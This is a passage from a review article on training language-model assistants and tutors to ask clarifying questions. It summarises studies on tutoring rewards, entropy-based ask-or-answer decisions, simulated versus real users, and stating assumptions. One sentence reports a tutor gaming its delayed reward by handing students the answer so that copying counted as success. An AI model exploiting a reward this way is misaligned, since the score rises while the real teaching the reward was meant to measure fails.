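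| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

With λ at 0, the reward depended only on what happened after the conversation, and the tutor learned to give away the answer. The student could still refer to the conversation, so copying counted as success. Delaying the rating helps only if the later outcome is the one that matters, which here would be the student's ability to solve a new problem some time afterwards. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. They also used no real students.

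*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a more detailed simulated student, with settings for traits such as attention and perseverance and a changing record of the skills it had mastered. The reward covered eight aspects of teaching and included a penalty for unnecessarily long lessons. After training, the average score, as graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 69.1 to 84.2. The score for not leaking answers rose from 41.1 to 76.5. Despite the penalty, lessons grew from 5.3 to 6.9 rounds.

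GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, two general models, scored even higher (85.7 and 90.4) when simply told to teach by questioning. The Gemini grader may have favoured Gemini 3 Flash, but the results suggest that a strong assistant can teach this way without special training.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the education company Eedi with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When pupils made a mistake in mathematics, they received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. A human tutor worked alone in some chats. In others, LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching, drafted questions and explanations that a human tutor could edit before sending.

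Pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after a LearnLM chat, 60.7% after a chat with a human alone and 56.2% after a hint. The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors has a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so it may be zero. The trial did not compare LearnLM with an ordinary model, or questioning with explaining, so it cannot show what the training or the questions contributed.

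The tutors' edits are better evidence about the drawbacks of questioning. Tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's drafts, and 44.3% of the changes adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating pupils. LearnLM would ask pupils to explain an answer they had already got right when they only wanted to move on. A reward for good questions needs to fall when the pupil has had enough, but a fixed penalty per turn does not depend on how the pupil is responding.

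### Asking when answers disagree

Labelling which requests need clarification is expensive, so some recent methods estimate it from uncertainty. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, had five language models answer the same request and grouped the answers by meaning. They measured disagreement by entropy:

E = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Five matching answers give an entropy of 0, a four-to-one split gives 0.50 and a three-to-two split gives 0.67. The threshold for suggesting a question was 0.45, so one dissenting model was enough. A separate model judged whether the request lacked essential information, and another resolved any conflict between the two signals.

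The researchers simulated a reply to each possible question, collected five new answers and chose the question that reduced entropy most. They used this procedure only to prepare about 10,000 training examples. The finished model, which has 8 billion parameters, decides whether to ask a question without running the procedure.

On one synthetic test, the trained model correctly chose between asking and answering 81.9% of the time, compared with 55.7% for Qwen3-8B, an untrained model of the same size. On CLAMBER, a broader test, it scored 65.2%, compared with 53.1% for Qwen3-8B. An earlier method that used about 120,000 examples did almost as well, with 81.3% and 64.2%, so the main improvement over previous work was that the new method needed less data. In a version trained only by imitation, removing the entropy-based selection of questions reduced the share of questions that addressed the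 right gap on the synthetic test from 55% to 43%.

In a small human evaluation by Yang and colleagues, people preferred the trained model's replies to those of most comparison models. Ties were more common against larger models, which often asked a reasonable question too.

Models can disagree even when a request is clear. Five models might give five different birthdays for an obscure person because none of them knows the date, and the user cannot supply it. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) trains an agent to tell which information it should get from the user and which it should check elsewhere.

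That method rewards a question by how much the reply raises the log probability of the right target, such as the user's true goal. If a reply raises the probability of the true goal from 25% to 80%, the reward is ln(0.80 / 0.25) ≈ 1.16. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also uses information gain to train agents to ask clarifying questions. This kind of reward credits useful questions without simulating the whole conversation, but information gain alone does not account for the user's time.

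### Simulated users and real ones

Nearly all these methods train on simulated users that tend to cooperate, write clearly and answer whatever the assistant asks. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether this matters. They trained copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, with different simulated users. One was a language model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to ChatGPT.

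The assistant trained with the role-playing user appeared to improve from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when AI judges scored its conversations with that same simulated user. But in a study of 283 people doing writing tasks, its replies won only 50.6% of comparisons with those of the starting model. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58.1%. Using a larger model to play the user produced a significantly better assistant only when that model had been fine-tuned on real messages.

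*StudentSim* (2026) reports a similar result for chess tutors. Competitive players gave higher ratings to a tutor that had learned with a model trained to simulate students than to one that had learned with GPT-5.4 playing the student.

Suh and colleagues rewarded general conversation quality and did not measure clarifying questions separately. Their participants also chose between two replies at every turn, which may undervalue questions. The study is therefore better evidence about simulated users than about the benefits of asking questions.

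Training a model with a simulated user can help real people. Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM with GPT-4o mini as the simulated user, then had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the starting model, and people finished in 10.4% less time.

The third assistant was the starting model with an instruction to ask questions. People took longest with it, and one user complained that it kept asking the same things. Some CollabLLM users also had to repeat information they had already given. A user of the starting model without that instruction complained instead that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

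People's ratings of the starting model fell later in the conversation, while those of the two assistants that asked questions rose. This is consistent with questions inconveniencing people at first and helping them later. Ratings of only the first reply would not have shown this change.

### Stating an assumption instead

An assistant can also answer the likeliest reading, state its assumption and invite a correction. In the example with two equally likely readings, half the users get the right answer at once. If the others notice the wrong assumption and correct it, they are in the same position as users whom the assistant had asked, so the approach is worth

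0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875

compared with 0.75 for asking first. This assumes that reading the wrong answer costs nothing. If it costs more than 0.25, asking is better. Asking is also better if half the users with the wrong answer fail to notice the mistake, because the value then falls to about 0.69.

Whether a model should ask first or answer based on an assumption depends largely on whether users can recognise a wrong assumption. Someone who reads "assuming you use an iPhone" can correct it immediately. A patient who reads advice based on the wrong diagnosis may not know that anything is wrong, so the case for asking first is stronger in medicine.

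Users may also be unable to answer a question until they have seen an attempt. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) studied vague criteria such as the "originality" of an essay, which could refer to its ideas, style or structure. They note that people may discover what they mean by a criterion only when they see it applied. Their system estimates how many interpretations a description allows, asks questions when there are many, and then shows a proposed measure that the user can inspect and revise.

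When a question has only a few readings, the assistant can answer them all. Zhang and colleagues leave this option for future work. In Chen and colleagues' example, a reply giving the liabilities for both 2018 and 2019 would have been shorter than the exchange about which year the user meant. Their training pairs label each reply as a question or an answer, as does CLAIM, so neither method directly compares a question with an answer that covers both readings.
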